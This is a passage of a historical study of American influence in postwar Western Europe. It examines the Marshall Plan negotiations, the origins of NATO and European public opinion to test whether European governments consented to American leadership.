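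Marshall took Kennan and Bohlen's advice and said at Harvard on 5 June that the initiative must come from Europe. Invitations came within two weeks in letters from the British, Italian and Dutch ambassadors, which are listed in the State Department's *The genesis of a European Recovery Program (June–September)*. Lundestad's critics could fairly say that Washington had solicited these requests, but it had not created the wish for money, which Europeans had been expressing since 1945. The Americans' new contribution was to get them to ask together, with a common programme.

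Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, moved fastest. By 18 June he was in Paris with his French counterpart, Georges Bidault. They agreed to invite the Soviet Union, but the British told Caffery that it might be best if the Russians refused, and that the French appeared to agree. The next day, Caffery reported that the French had promised to go ahead even without the Soviets. He had also seen a British list of the aid they wanted, with raw materials, food and animal feed first, then machinery, and credits last.

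Clayton met British ministers in London a few days later. Bevin asked whether the United States would support Britain if it went ahead with the others and left the Russians out, and Clayton said it would. Clayton also thought the Soviet Union would struggle to make a case for emergency aid because it had food, fuel and gold. Bevin was willing to challenge the Americans. When they discussed balanced budgets, he warned them against seeming to force deflation on the French, and reminded them how long the British had blamed the United States for their troubles in the Depression.

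The Soviet leadership learned of the talks almost at once through a TASS report, *Telegram from the correspondent of TASU in London* (1947), which its editors believe helped to deepen suspicion of the Plan. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, came to Paris at the end of June and left within a week. According to the Foreign Office historians' *What's the context?* (2017), he objected that a joint programme would put small states under the control of great ones and divide Europe in two. Caffery reported that by 4 July Bidault was ready to go "full speed ahead", although he would not give unconditional agreement on German industry.

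The House of Commons learned very little of this. Phil Piratin, a Communist member, asked what message Clayton had brought about Marshall's offer. The government replied on 1 July that he had brought none (Hansard, 1947). This was narrowly true, since Clayton could not commit his government. But he had just discussed the offer in three meetings with the cabinet's senior members, and had confirmed that a memorandum Bevin was taking to Paris reflected the American approach.

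Sixteen governments met in Paris on 12 July. Czechoslovakia had accepted and then withdrawn under Soviet pressure. The conference set up a Committee of European Economic Cooperation to write a joint request. Oliver Franks, an Oxford philosopher who had been a senior wartime official, chaired the committee.

### The Americans edit the European report

The committee began by adding up what each country thought it needed. Lundestad gives the total as $28 billion over four years. The Press (1947), a New Zealand newspaper, put the tentative figure at $29 billion and reported that alarmed American officials insisted Congress would never approve such a sum. Washington sent Kennan to Paris. The *New York Herald Tribune*, as quoted in the N.Z. Press Association's *Recovery in Europe*, saw this as the end of the American "hands off" policy.

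In the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to Diplomatic Representatives* of 7 September, Robert Lovett, the acting secretary of state, told his diplomats of a plan for "bringing pressure directly on participating governments". Three days later Clayton, Douglas and Caffery met the committee's five-member executive, which thought its report was ready to sign. Time's *Unacceptable, Unconvincing* describes two hours of "friendly advice" from Clayton in the embassy library. The Americans then asked for six changes. Caffery listed them in a telegram of 12 September, with Franks's guess at how each would be received.

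| American request | Franks's estimate |
|---|---|
| Make each country answerable to the others for its production targets | Hopeful |
| Stop implying that currencies could be stabilised only after aid began | Acceptable |
| Commit members to reduce and eventually eliminate trade barriers among themselves | No further progress likely after two weeks of hard negotiation |
| List most capital equipment separately, for the World Bank and other lenders to finance | Acceptable |
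| Postpone the ministers' meeting, and recess the conference instead of closing it | A political matter for governments |
| Promise a permanent organisation to review each country's performance | A political matter for governments |

The pressure worked quickly on some governments. The Dutch delegate said that the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg would not sign a report that Washington called unacceptable, and France changed its position overnight. Norway objected that it could do nothing about British coal production and did not see why it should take on obligations about it. Within a day the executive had agreed to postpone the ministers' meeting by a week and call the report provisional, subject to the approval of their governments. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* records that Bevin told Douglas this suited him. On 14 September Caffery reported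 that embassy staff had then arranged to go through the whole general report with the conference and had added a further point on exchange rates.

The Spectator's *Recovery in Paris* (1947) called all this a "drastic American incursion into European planning", but said the conference had recovered well. On 22 September ministers signed the report, which put the four-year deficit at about $22 billion. The same day, Lovett told his ambassadors to expect substantial further work in Paris (State Department, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom*).

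The threat behind the pressure was that Congress would not pay. By the standard of the previous section, that is hard bargaining and not coercion, since the United States did not owe Europe the money and was offering to make it better off. The Americans could not easily have withheld the money, either. Lovett's instructions mention the rapid deterioration of France, Italy and Britain, which would probably require American action before the end of the year. A donor that expects its clients to collapse without its money cannot credibly threaten to withhold it for long. That probably explains why two weeks of American pressure over trade barriers achieved so little. Caffery judged that the report would be grey, and that the shade would depend on whether one compared it with American wishes or with the history of western Europe.

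### The money and its conditions

In December 1947 Truman asked Congress for $17 billion over a little more than four years. Congress refused to commit itself to a total and voted the money a year at a time. Lundestad says that it provided $14 billion, while the usual figure is about $13 billion. Both are reasonable, because the total depends on whether one counts the money Congress made available or the money the agency spent, and on whether one includes the emergency aid that France, Italy and Austria received before the Plan. It also depends on the end date. *What's the context?* counts only the years 1948 to 1950 and gets $12 billion, of which Britain received the largest share, $2.7 billion. On any of these counts the Europeans received about half of their first estimate, which never became a formal request because the Americans had talked it down before anyone signed.

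The first condition concerned trade. The Americans wanted West European countries to stop protecting their markets from one another, and Britain to stop charging lower tariffs on Commonwealth goods than on American ones. In August 1947 tariff negotiations in Geneva were going badly while a British mission was in Washington to discuss the loan. Lovett linked the two in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Consulate at Geneva* (1947), noting that a senior British trade official was "fully aware" of the connection. Britain nevertheless kept most of its Commonwealth preferences in the agreement that followed. The Americans did better with import quotas. In May 1950 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, handed Bevin a paper, now in the State Department's records, that called for countries to drop quotas aimed at particular partners as soon as a new European Payments Union began. The Union, which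 let members settle their debts to one another as a group, started that year with $350 million of American capital. Over the next few years, members removed most of their quotas on each other's goods.

A second condition restricted trade with Eastern Europe. The Paris report had assumed that imports of coal, grain and timber from the East would grow. But the 1948 act that set up the Plan directed the American administrator to refuse, as far as practicable, to provide supplies for making goods bound for Eastern Europe if the United States would not license those goods for export itself. From late 1949 the allies drew up common lists of forbidden goods in an informal committee in Paris, where the British and French argued for shorter lists than the Americans wanted. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods east, but the law allowed exceptions and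 presidents granted them.

Counterpart funds were the most ingenious of the conditions. Most of the aid came as goods, not cash. Suppose a French miller wanted $1 million of American wheat. The Economic Cooperation Administration, the agency that ran the Plan, paid the American exporter in dollars. The miller paid for the wheat in francs, which went to the French government, and the government had to deposit them in a special account, the counterpart fund. The money belonged to France, but the government could spend it only on purposes the Americans had approved, and had to set aside 5 per cent for the Americans to spend on administrative costs and raw materials.

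France had therefore obtained wheat without spending scarce dollars, and it also had a fund of francs. The francs were only partly a gain, because the wheat was the real addition to what the French could consume, and spending the francs added to demand just as printing them would have done. While the francs stayed locked in the account, they were out of circulation, which held down prices. So the power to release them gave the Americans some influence over another country's inflation and public investment. France used most of its fund for Monnet's modernisation plan, while Britain used nearly all of its own to repay government debt, which left the Americans with little to supervise there.

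In 1948 American officials in Paris held back French counterpart funds while they pressed one weak cabinet after another for tighter budgets. But they usually released the money, because a cabinet that fell without it might have been followed by something worse for Washington. The title of Chiarella Esposito's 1994 study of the funds in France and Italy, *America's Feeble Weapon*, refers to this weak leverage.

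### Who shaped the result

Two historians worked through these archives in the 1980s and came to different conclusions. In *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984), the British economic historian Alan Milward argued that Europe was running out of dollars in 1947 because it was recovering so fast, not because it was collapsing. Its ambitious investment programmes depended on imports of American machinery. In his view, the aid let governments continue with national plans they had already made. He thought Washington mostly failed in its larger aim of uniting Western Europe politically and economically, and that the Europeans later built a more limited kind of integration for their own reasons.

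The American historian Michael Hogan gave the United States a larger role in *The Marshall Plan* (1987). He saw the Plan as an attempt to export the settlement that business, labour and government had reached in America under the New Deal: a large single market, high productivity, and institutions above the nation state to manage conflict. In his account the Europeans, above all the British, kept adapting the design, so Western Europe was only partly remade on the American model.

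The two historians disagree less than they seem to, and much of their disagreement concerns cases where Europeans and Americans wanted the same thing. In May 1950 France proposed to pool its coal and steel with West Germany's. Washington had urged Paris to take the lead in Europe and was delighted, but France also had its own pressing reasons to want some control over German industry. The outcome is consistent with both historians' accounts and doesn't show who influenced whom, so demands that Europeans disliked are a better test.

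One such demand was for a customs union, in which West European states would abolish tariffs on one another's goods and adopt a common tariff towards the rest of the world. The British Treasury and Board of Trade opposed this because of Britain's trade with the Commonwealth, and the Paris conference produced only a study group. Britain also made sure that the permanent organisation, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, had no authority over its member governments. Congress later wrote into the law that American policy was to encourage the unification of Europe. In June, The Spectator (1950) remarked that, for the Americans, the real news in a Labour Party statement on European unity was the party's lack of faith in American objectives. By then Britain had resisted American pressure to integrate for nearly three years, and it was still receiving more Marshall aid than any other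 country.

On this evidence, Milward is more convincing than Hogan about integration, at least up to 1950. Hogan's case is stronger on payments and quotas, where American money changed what was feasible. But Britain was the ally Washington most needed to keep, and the Netherlands or Norway might have suffered considerably for a refusal that did London no harm. The three Benelux governments were ready to sign only what Washington would accept, which suggests that they thought so.

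### Which conditions of consent the records support

The sixteen governments met the authority condition fairly well. Most answered to elected parliaments, though Portugal's did not, and those parliaments could later debate the terms. They had less chance to influence the bargaining. The State Department's *The Washington conversations on European economic cooperation* records Lovett telling an American committee that open discussion of the programme would cause "extreme repercussions abroad". Bevin's government was just as reticent. Ministers knew the main American demands by September 1947, so they met the information condition better than their voters did, but they could not know how much money would come, because Congress decided that year by year. The sterling crisis shows that informed consent requires more than knowing the terms, since British ministers had read, argued over and signed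 the convertibility clause without understanding how it would affect them.

The loan requests of 1945 and 1946 are Lundestad's best evidence that European consent was independent, because they came before any American campaign to produce them. The joint request of 1947 is weaker evidence, since American officials had planned to elicit it and then helped to edit it. It is more doubtful still that the requests covered all the powers the United States gained. Governments that had asked for food and machinery ended up discussing their budgets, quotas and trade with Poland. They negotiated each point and often won, so the powers they granted were broader than they had first offered, but still limited. Consent to the aid was revocable in Britain's case, since Britain stopped taking it at the end of 1950, once its reserves had recovered, and suffered no penalty. However, an aid programme with a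 closing date is easy to leave, and military protection might be harder to give up.

The alternatives condition is the hardest to judge from diplomatic papers. Two American decisions, the abrupt end of Lend-Lease and the convertibility clause, left Britain in a worse position than the war had. If Milward is right that the crisis was a shortage of dollars rather than a collapse, most governments could have refused the aid and managed with tighter rationing and slower investment, so their acceptance would be good evidence of consent. If Clayton was right that disintegration was months away, they had very little choice. We can't tell from the telegrams which of them was right, because Clayton also needed his forecast to persuade Congress to fund the aid.

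## Diplomatic records of the Atlantic alliance

European governments began asking for American military protection before any Marshall aid had reached them. Their requests and the American replies fill much of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, 1948, volume III, and 1949, volume IV. Washington turned down a British request for secret defence talks at the start of February 1948, but agreed to a similar request on 12 March, a day after receiving it. Anyone who thinks that Europe drew America into the alliance has to explain why Washington changed its answer.

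### The circle of February 1948

In December 1947 the American, British, French and Soviet foreign ministers met in London and again failed to agree about Germany. Marshall paid Bevin a farewell call on the evening of 17 December, according to the State Department's *British Memorandum of Conversation*. Bevin suggested a Western grouping that would include the United States. He described it as a spiritual federation of the West, not a formal alliance.

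British officials were discussing a West European security group in May 1944, when the Soviet Union was still an ally, according to the Historical Association's *Britain and the Formation of NATO*, so it would be hard to argue that the Americans had planted this idea. In cabinet papers of January 1948, presented in Dissent's *Ernest Bevin’s Third Force Memos*, Bevin hoped that Western Europe could become a third force alongside the two great powers, and did not take American leadership for granted. Some Americans shared his hope. *Shaping the postwar balance of power* (1992), by the political scientist Steve Weber, quotes a memorandum of 21 January in which John Hickerson, who ran the State Department's European office, wanted a European organisation "strong enough to say no" to both the Soviet Union and the United States.

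On 27 January 1948 Bevin had Lord Inverchapel, the British ambassador in Washington, ask Lovett for secret talks on defence. Inverchapel wrote in a letter that day, *The British Ambassador (Inverchapel) to the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), that "Western Europe cannot yet stand on its own feet without assurance of support". Bevin accepted that the Americans might find it difficult to promise troops, but he wanted them to join Britain in a general commitment to go to war with an aggressor.

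Inverchapel also admitted that Britain could not say what part it would play on the continent if war came. *Protecting the Northern flank, or keeping the Cold War out of Scandinavia* (Folly, 2012) explains why. The heads of the British navy and air force believed that Britain could defend itself as long as it did not waste its strength in France, and on 4 February the chiefs of staff confirmed that they would send no forces to defend Western Europe. So the continent's weakness was partly a British choice, and Britain was more responsible than the United States for worsening the alternatives open to France and the Low Countries.

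Lovett declined the talks on 2 February. Four days later Inverchapel wrote again to say that the Europeans were unlikely to build a working union unless America helped to guarantee their security, but the Americans would not discuss a guarantee until the union was built. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian prime minister, shared the British view. Lundestad notes that Spaak thought a defence agreement without the United States had no practical value.

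Hickerson's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Office of European Affairs* (1948) records Lovett's answer. He said the Marshall Plan was before Congress as an economic programme with no new military commitments, and news of a military request might lead Congress to reject it. The British proposals were also so vague that he felt he was being asked to "pour concrete before we see the blueprints". He then corrected the ambassador, who had written that Marshall approved of the treaties Britain and France were offering their neighbours. Marshall had endorsed only the general idea of a union.

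Those treaties were modelled on the Anglo-French Treaty of Dunkirk of 1947, which was aimed at Germany. Hickerson thought them a poor start. In response, Inverchapel said he would assume that Washington preferred a pact like the Rio Treaty, which the United States had signed with Latin American states the year before. As with the Marshall Plan, the Americans kept saying that the initiative must come from Europe, but they also had views about what Europeans should propose.

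### Prague, Helsinki and Oslo

On 25 February Communists completed their seizure of power in Prague, while Stalin was pressing Finland to sign a treaty of mutual assistance. Bevin told the American ambassador in London that the next six to eight weeks would be crucial, but according to Folly he got no direct response. On 4 March Bidault appealed to Marshall for closer political collaboration between Europe and America, and for military collaboration as soon as possible. Even de Gaulle, then out of office, asked the Americans to make their support for European defence as precise and explicit as their economic aid, in a speech reported in Time's *Our Poor Old World*.

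Then, on 8 March, the Norwegian foreign minister, Halvard Lange, told the British and American ambassadors that three sources had warned him to expect a Soviet demand for a pact. He said Norway would refuse and asked what help it could expect if the Soviet Union attacked. The American ambassador replied that he was in no position to discuss policy. The British Foreign Office (1948) proposed that British and American diplomats should "infuse some courage into the Norwegian Government".

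In an aide-mémoire of 11 March, the British Embassy (1948) told the State Department that Norway's fall would bring Russia to the Atlantic and that only a bold move could prevent it. Bevin proposed an Atlantic pact that would include the United States, alongside the treaty Britain was already negotiating in Brussels and a third scheme for the Mediterranean. He warned that the alternative was to repeat "our experience with Hitler". Marshall agreed the next day to talks on an Atlantic security system.

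Folly doubts that anyone in London expected an attack, although many histories of NATO trace the treaty directly to Lange's message. The Foreign Office soon decided that the rumours were baseless and worried more that Norway would lose its nerve, or that Norwegian Communists would cause trouble from within. In Folly's reading, Bevin saw an opportunity to ask again for what he had wanted since December.

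He exaggerated, but he may not have misled anyone. Inverchapel reported on 10 March that the State Department did not at first think Lange needed an answer. If American officials were that calm about Norway, it probably wasn't what changed Marshall's mind two days later. Events in Prague are a more likely explanation. Weber notes that on 28 February Marshall was already writing of "protracted security guarantees" for Europe. The obstacle in Congress was also shrinking, since the Senate passed the Marshall Plan bill on 13 March.

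Between January and March, Bevin changed the label on his request but hardly changed its substance, so the substance alone cannot explain the new answer. In January he had asked for help with a European union, and in March he asked the Americans to join an Atlantic system. Lovett said that summer that an "Atlantic" grouping would make a tremendous difference to the commitments the United States could undertake.

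The episode also bears on the information condition. Norwegian planners assumed that Britain would defend their country. British planners had no intention of doing so and were careful not to let the Norwegians find out. Norway was therefore choosing its protectors while one of them, a European ally, misled it.

### Secret talks and a Senate resolution

American, British and Canadian officials met at the Pentagon from 22 March to 1 April without telling the French. One of the British diplomats, Donald Maclean, was a Soviet agent, so Stalin probably learned of the talks before the French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, did. The officials recommended an Atlantic treaty, but the American delegates insisted that the paper stay secret and count only as a State Department working document. In a 1983 article, the Dutch historians Cees Wiebes and Bert Zeeman call these talks the launching of the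 treaty. That fairly describes the ideas, but nobody in the room could bind the United States. Kennan, the most important sceptic, was away in Asia.

By then the five Brussels powers had committed to defend one another without waiting for an American guarantee. They signed their treaty on 17 March, and on the same day Truman told Congress that the United States would match the Europeans' determination to defend themselves with an equal determination to help them.

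Truman's party did not control the Senate, and an election was coming. The State Department therefore worked with Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, on a resolution advising the president to associate the United States with collective defence arrangements. In *Enduring Alliance*, the historian Timothy Sayle describes the resolution as political cover for negotiating a new agreement. The Senate passed it on 11 June by 64 votes to 4. It required that any such arrangement rest on "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". Vandenberg worried that even this wording would encourage Europeans to depend on America. Weber reports that Lovett then told the British to expect no commitment, even an informal one, until the Brussels powers organised their own defence better.

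### The dumbbell

Kennan and Bohlen had in mind another arrangement, later known as the dumbbell. Western Europe and North America would be the two weights, connected by a promise of support and probably a supply of arms, but they would not belong to a single alliance. Kennan thought that the Soviet danger was mainly political and that a military alliance would harden the division of Europe. He also wanted a Europe that could eventually do without American protection.

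The idea came up when the Americans and Canadians met the Brussels powers in Washington that July. The State Department's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1948) record Kennan's hope that by the end of the Marshall Plan, or sooner, Europe would be "militarily capable of taking care of itself". He and Bohlen did not believe the Soviet Union had planned an attack, but thought it might stumble into a war from which it could not retreat. The French ambassador, Henri Bonnet, recalled that everyone at the previous meeting had agreed there was no direct threat of war. The diplomats were designing an alliance mostly to give Europeans confidence.

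The Dutch ambassador, Eelco van Kleffens, proposed a peach instead, with the Brussels Treaty as the hard stone and a softer Atlantic pact around it. Lester Pearson said Canada would not guarantee the Brussels powers unilaterally, and Lovett said the United States could not contemplate doing so either. Canada had another reason to dislike the dumbbell, which would have left it alone at one end with its much larger neighbour. The Canadian diplomat Escott Reid, who worked on the treaty and wrote a history of it in 1977, wanted an Atlantic community that did more than organise armies.

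Europeans thus turned down a plan meant to make them less dependent, which is good evidence for Lundestad. A great power bent on domination would not have had senior officials arguing for its clients' independence. But the Americans also had their own strategic reasons to prefer the peach to the dumbbell. Lovett said that joining with the Brussels powers alone would not adequately protect the United States, which needed Greenland, Iceland and other Atlantic territory to reach Europe in a war.

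### Automatic help and Article 5

Above all, Europeans wanted certainty that the United States would come to their defense. It had stayed out of the First World War for nearly three years and the Second for more than two. Bonnet wanted the treaty to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. Lovett replied that an attack on an ally could not automatically take the United States into war, because the American constitution required Congress to decide first.

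The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. If senators approved an automatic promise to defend allies, a Soviet attack on Norway would in effect commit the United States to war without a vote of Congress. The Senate had refused to join the League of Nations partly for this reason. Pearson saw a solution in the Rio Treaty, which treated an attack on one member as an attack on all but let each country choose its response.

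| | Brussels, 1948 | Rio, 1947 | North Atlantic, 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help owed to a member under attack | All the military and other aid in the others' power | Assistance of a kind each state may choose | Such action as each state "deems necessary" |
| Armed force | Part of the duty | No state need use it without its consent | Named as one possible action |
| Earliest exit | After fifty years | Two years after giving notice | After twenty years, with a year's notice |

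The negotiators sent their governments a joint paper, *Washington Exploratory Conversations on Security* (1948), on 9 September. It contained a compromise on the promise of help, and Weber judges that on the important points the compromise was almost entirely American.

A stronger draft from December 1948 obliged each member to take such military or other action "as may be necessary". Senators objected, and in a debate on 14 February 1949 several denied that the treaty could commit the United States to fight. Dean Acheson, who had succeeded Marshall the month before, tried to calm the ambassadors. The N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Undertakings in Atlantic Pact* quotes a report that he promised them a pact "with teeth in it".

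On 8 March, in the British Cabinet's *The North Atlantic Pact* (1949), Bevin told his colleagues that he would have preferred "as may be necessary" to "as it deems necessary", but the Senate leaders would not give way. The wording they insisted on lets Washington decide what the situation requires, whereas Bevin's would have let an ally argue that Washington had done too little. The Europeans did get "the use of armed force" into Article 5 and "constitutional processes" out of it, but the second phrase reappeared in Article 11.

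Bevin still called the outcome very satisfactory. The Europeans had asked for a guarantee and accepted a much weaker one, which shows that their bargaining power was limited. But they understood what they were signing, and they met the information condition better than Britain had with the convertibility clause. The Brussels powers had bound one another for fifty years, and when it came to exit terms, they worried more that the Americans would leave than that they might want to leave themselves.

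### Planning groups and a supreme commander

After such a cautious promise, Europeans looked for stronger assurance in the alliance's military organisation. In September 1949 NATO set up five regional planning groups. France pleaded with the United States to join the three that covered northern, western and southern Europe. The Americans agreed to full membership only in the groups for the North Atlantic Ocean and for Canada and the United States. In the other three, they agreed to help with planning as they thought appropriate. Full membership in those groups would have implied that American divisions would help defend Western Europe on the ground, and American commanders had no plans to send more divisions.

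After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Europeans feared that Germany might be next, and NATO had very little with which to stop an invasion. That autumn its military experts were drafting emergency measures around the twelve divisions then available, according to Time's *Toward Shape*. European governments asked for more American troops and an American supreme commander. They wanted an American because Article 5 had left the decision to go to war to Congress, and Washington would find it hard to stay out of a war in which its own general commanded the allied forces.

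In September 1950 Truman announced that he would send more troops to Europe. His government made an American commander and an integrated force conditional on European efforts, including West German rearmament, which the French resisted for months. In December NATO's ministers asked Truman to release Eisenhower for the post, and Truman named him almost at once. The ministers were formally requesting something both sides already expected. Their request was sincere, but it came with American conditions they would not have chosen.

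Senators then argued for three months about whether the president could send the troops without their permission. In April 1951 they approved four divisions and asked Truman not to send more without consulting Congress. Eisenhower did not expect the troops to stay long. That February he had written to a friend that the whole project would have failed if they had not gone home within ten years.

### Reluctant members and unwelcome ones

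The phrase "European requests" obscures differences among governments. In May 1948 Sweden proposed a Scandinavian defence pact with Norway and Denmark that would be independent of the great powers. Denmark was keen because it expected no help from the West. Norway wanted any pact to be linked to Britain and the United States, and the talks broke down in January 1949.

American pressure played some part. The United States made it known that its allies would get arms first, which made a neutral pact less attractive. An American diplomat in Stockholm told startled Swedish businessmen that, in a war, bombers would destroy Sweden's factories to keep them from the Soviet Union. Folly reports a consensus among historians that geography, tradition and domestic politics mattered more than outside pressure. Refusing to arm a neutral country does not wrong it if nobody owed it the arms, but threatening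 to bomb its factories does. That threat does not seem to have moved the Swedes, however.

Norway then joined on narrower terms. Moscow had asked about Norway's intentions and offered it a non-aggression pact. Norway's reply, which the State Department received in March, mentioned an inquiry into the "forms and conditions" of taking part in an Atlantic system. Norway had already promised not to open bases to foreign forces unless it was attacked or threatened with attack. The Press Association's *Norwegian Treaty with West* describes the compromise, under which Norwegians would enlarge their own harbours and airfields so that allied help could arrive in a war. Denmark, left without a Scandinavian alternative, followed Norway into the treaty and also came to refuse foreign bases in peacetime, although it let the Americans stay in Greenland.

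Iceland had no army, and its ministers obtained an assurance that it would not have to accept foreign troops in peacetime. Two years later, with war in Korea, its government agreed to take American troops. Norway's limit held. The Nordic reservations are the clearest examples in these records of weaker states limiting what they consented to.

In several of these cases, the stronger powers sought out the weaker states. In the July talks the Canadian ambassador, Hume Wrong, observed that countries such as Iceland, Portugal and Ireland had less reason to join because they had stayed out of both world wars, or at least escaped enemy occupation. Yet the allies would need their territory. According to the British documents in *Negotiation and signature of the North Atlantic Treaty*, the State Department was preparing on 1 January 1949 to sound out the Irish and Portuguese governments about membership.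 The allies welcomed Portugal as a member despite its dictatorship, in large part because it held the Azores.

Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Italy and Portugal had little say over the text of the treaty, which Acheson had settled with Britain, Canada, France and the Benelux countries. Bevin's paper of 8 March set out a plan to send them the text on the Friday and publish it the following Tuesday. Norway had entered the talks only days before. Five of the twelve signatories were therefore invited to agree to a treaty that others had written.

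Greece and Turkey wanted to join the alliance but were at first kept out. Lovett had warned that American help would spread "so thin that it would not feed anyone" if one regional pact led to another. Van Kleffens thought that Greece might have some kind of association but was not a real member of the North Atlantic area. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records that Acheson resisted when Bevin asked for a joint declaration of interest in Greece, Turkey and Iran. The allies turned down Turkey's application for membership in 1950 but admitted both countries in 1952. Bevin's plan of March 1948 included Spain only "when it has a democratic regime", and Spain did not join until 1982. An invitation evidently had little effect when Washington or its main allies saw no advantage in accepting it.

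### How far Europe drew America in

The records support Lundestad's warning against taking his argument too far, though European influence varied considerably between decisions.

European influence was weakest over the decision to negotiate. Bevin asked the United States for talks in January 1948 without success, then succeeded when he asked again after the Communist coup in Prague. In *The American Origins of NATO* (1984), Peter Foot argues that the perceived Soviet challenge was necessary for American membership but does not fully explain it, because the Truman administration was also planning further ahead. If he is right, Stalin and Bevin were both pushing the United States towards a commitment that some Americans already intended to make.

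The choice of a treaty owes more to Europeans. In the spring of 1948 Kennan and Bohlen would have settled for a presidential declaration and military aid. Robert Taft, the treaty's leading critic in the Senate, later proposed simply extending the Monroe Doctrine to Europe. That doctrine warned outside powers to keep out of the western hemisphere. Taft's plan might have deterred Stalin just as well, but it would have given Europeans no part in joint decisions and no text to hold Washington to. Bevin kept insisting on a binding treaty, and Hickerson, who wanted one too, could point to European demands when he argued with his colleagues. Without that pressure the United States might well have protected Western Europe anyway, but through a promise it could withdraw at any time.

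Anderson argues in *Weapon of Power, Matrix of Management* that NATO encouraged European integration by relieving states of responsibility for their own defence, while also checking unwanted bids for autonomy. This fits badly with 1948, when Hickerson and Kennan wanted a Europe that could refuse them, but better with the period after 1950, once an American general commanded the allied forces. An arrangement can come to limit the weaker party's independence even if nobody designed it to, and the Europeans had asked for the features of NATO that limited theirs.

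Bevin, at least, foresaw this. Weber quotes him, the minister who did most to invite the Americans, telling the cabinet that the closest association with the United States was essential, although it might require "the subordination of British and European interests to those of the United States". But he said this in private, so the people he represented had no chance to weigh that part of the bargain.

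## Opinion polls, elections and American interference

No European electorate voted on American leadership, and none of the governments that signed the North Atlantic Treaty held a referendum on it. To judge whether those governments spoke for their peoples, we have to combine opinion polls, parliamentary votes, and elections fought mostly over other issues. We also need to know whether people's opinions were their own, which is harder to establish in countries where the United States was spending money to change those opinions.

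### What the polls measured

Lundestad cites only a few polls. In January 1946, 70 per cent of Britons approved of the American loan. In France in 1945, 47 per cent preferred American influence and 23 per cent preferred Soviet influence. In October 1947, 63 per cent of Germans in the American occupation zone trusted the United States to treat Germany fairly. Norwegian opinion was more sceptical.

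The British figure is easy to overinterpret. The House of Commons had accepted the loan by 345 votes to 98 the month before, so people were giving their opinion of a settled matter. The alternative to the loan was tighter rationing, and respondents could approve of the loan while still resenting its terms.

The French question is closer to Lundestad's thesis because it was about influence. It was also asked before the Truman Doctrine or the Marshall Plan could have affected the answers. American troops had helped to liberate the country the year before, but a preference based on gratitude for real help is not manufactured. A Gramscian such as Pass (2019), in *Construction and Projection of US Hegemony*, would look for earlier influences on French opinion, such as Hollywood and the YMCA. However, 30 per cent of the French chose neither power, and people can prefer one foreign power's influence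 to another's without wanting either. The 23 per cent who chose the Soviet Union is close to the 26 per cent who voted Communist that October, so those answers may mostly have reflected party loyalty.

The German figure is the weakest evidence of consent. The surveys were run by the American military government, which also controlled rations, newspaper licences and the purge of former Nazis from their jobs. Germans who distrusted the Americans had good reason not to tell their interviewers. Perhaps more surprisingly, 37 per cent still did not express trust. Even sincere trust in an occupier's fairness is not an invitation, since the Germans had no national government that could have invited the Americans or asked them to leave.

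The polls also cover only four of the sixteen countries that took Marshall aid, and pollsters did not ask the same question in all four. They make it unlikely that pro-American governments in Britain and France were defying their publics, but they are much weaker evidence about how far those publics wanted American influence to go.

### Parliaments and elections

Votes on the North Atlantic Treaty cover more countries. In six European parliaments the main votes in 1949 went as follows.

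| Country | Month | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | March | 119 | 23 |
| Norway | March | 130 | 13 |
| Iceland | March | 37 | 13 |
| Britain | May | 333 | 6 |
| Italy | July | 323 | 160 |
| France | July | 395 | 189 |

In France and Italy the treaty passed by about two to one, and most of the opposition came from Communists and their allies. The French Communist Party had won 28 per cent of the vote in November 1946, more than any other party. In Italy the Communists won 19 per cent that year and the Socialists, who worked closely with them, another 21. Many of these voters cared more about wages, or about the Communists' record in the wartime resistance, than about Soviet foreign policy. Still, a large minority in both countries supported parties that opposed ties with the United States, and the governments invited the Americans over that minority's objections.

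Most members of these parliaments had won their seats before anyone proposed an Atlantic treaty. Norwegian voters could punish theirs in October 1949, six months after the Storting approved the treaty by ten to one. The governing Labour Party gained seats, and the Communists, who had opposed the treaty, lost all eleven of theirs. The election is better evidence of public opinion than the Storting vote, and it suggests that Norwegian scepticism was not very strong or that it faded once the country had joined.

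Iceland was less peaceful. On 30 March 1949, while the Althing debated the treaty, several thousand people from a country of about 140,000 gathered outside in Reykjavik. Protesters broke the parliament's windows with stones, and the police used clubs and tear gas. The treaty's opponents wanted a referendum, which the Althing refused. They had a reasonable case, because Icelanders had voted directly on leaving the Danish crown only five years earlier, and an unarmed country's entry into a military alliance was arguably a comparably important decision. But the riot does not show that most Icelanders agreed with them. The Socialists, the main party against the treaty, won just under a fifth of the vote that autumn, about the same share as in 1946.

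The signatories therefore have a fairly good claim to have spoken for majorities, except in Portugal, where the dictatorship had chosen the assembly. The Italian parliament is a special case because the United States had worked hard to decide who would sit in it.

### The Communists leave office

Communists served in the French and Italian governments until May 1947, when each country's prime minister removed them. Historians on the left have long suspected that the United States ordered the removals.

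The Socialist prime minister of France, Paul Ramadier, had a domestic reason to dismiss his Communist ministers. After a strike at the Renault works spread, they voted in parliament against their own government's wage policy, and he dismissed them the next day, as most prime ministers would have done. Four days later the World Bank, in which the United States had the largest vote, approved a $250 million loan to France. French leaders knew the dismissals would please American officials, but the loan talks had begun long before the strike, and the dispute over wages would probably have broken up the coalition anyway.

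Italy's case is more complicated and unusually well documented. In *Taking Off the Gloves*, the historian James Miller (1983) found no sign that Americans suggested dropping the left from the government when the Christian Democratic prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, visited Washington in January 1947. Senators Taft and Vandenberg did tell him that a stable government that protected American interests could count on support. On 28 April De Gasperi wrote to Truman, asked for more economic aid and offered to reshuffle his coalition. The letter had not yet arrived when, on 1 May, Marshall asked his ambassador in Rome, James Dunn, whether De Gasperi could form a government without the left. The next day Italy's ambassador in Washington, Alberto Tarchiani, sounded out the State Department about the same idea.

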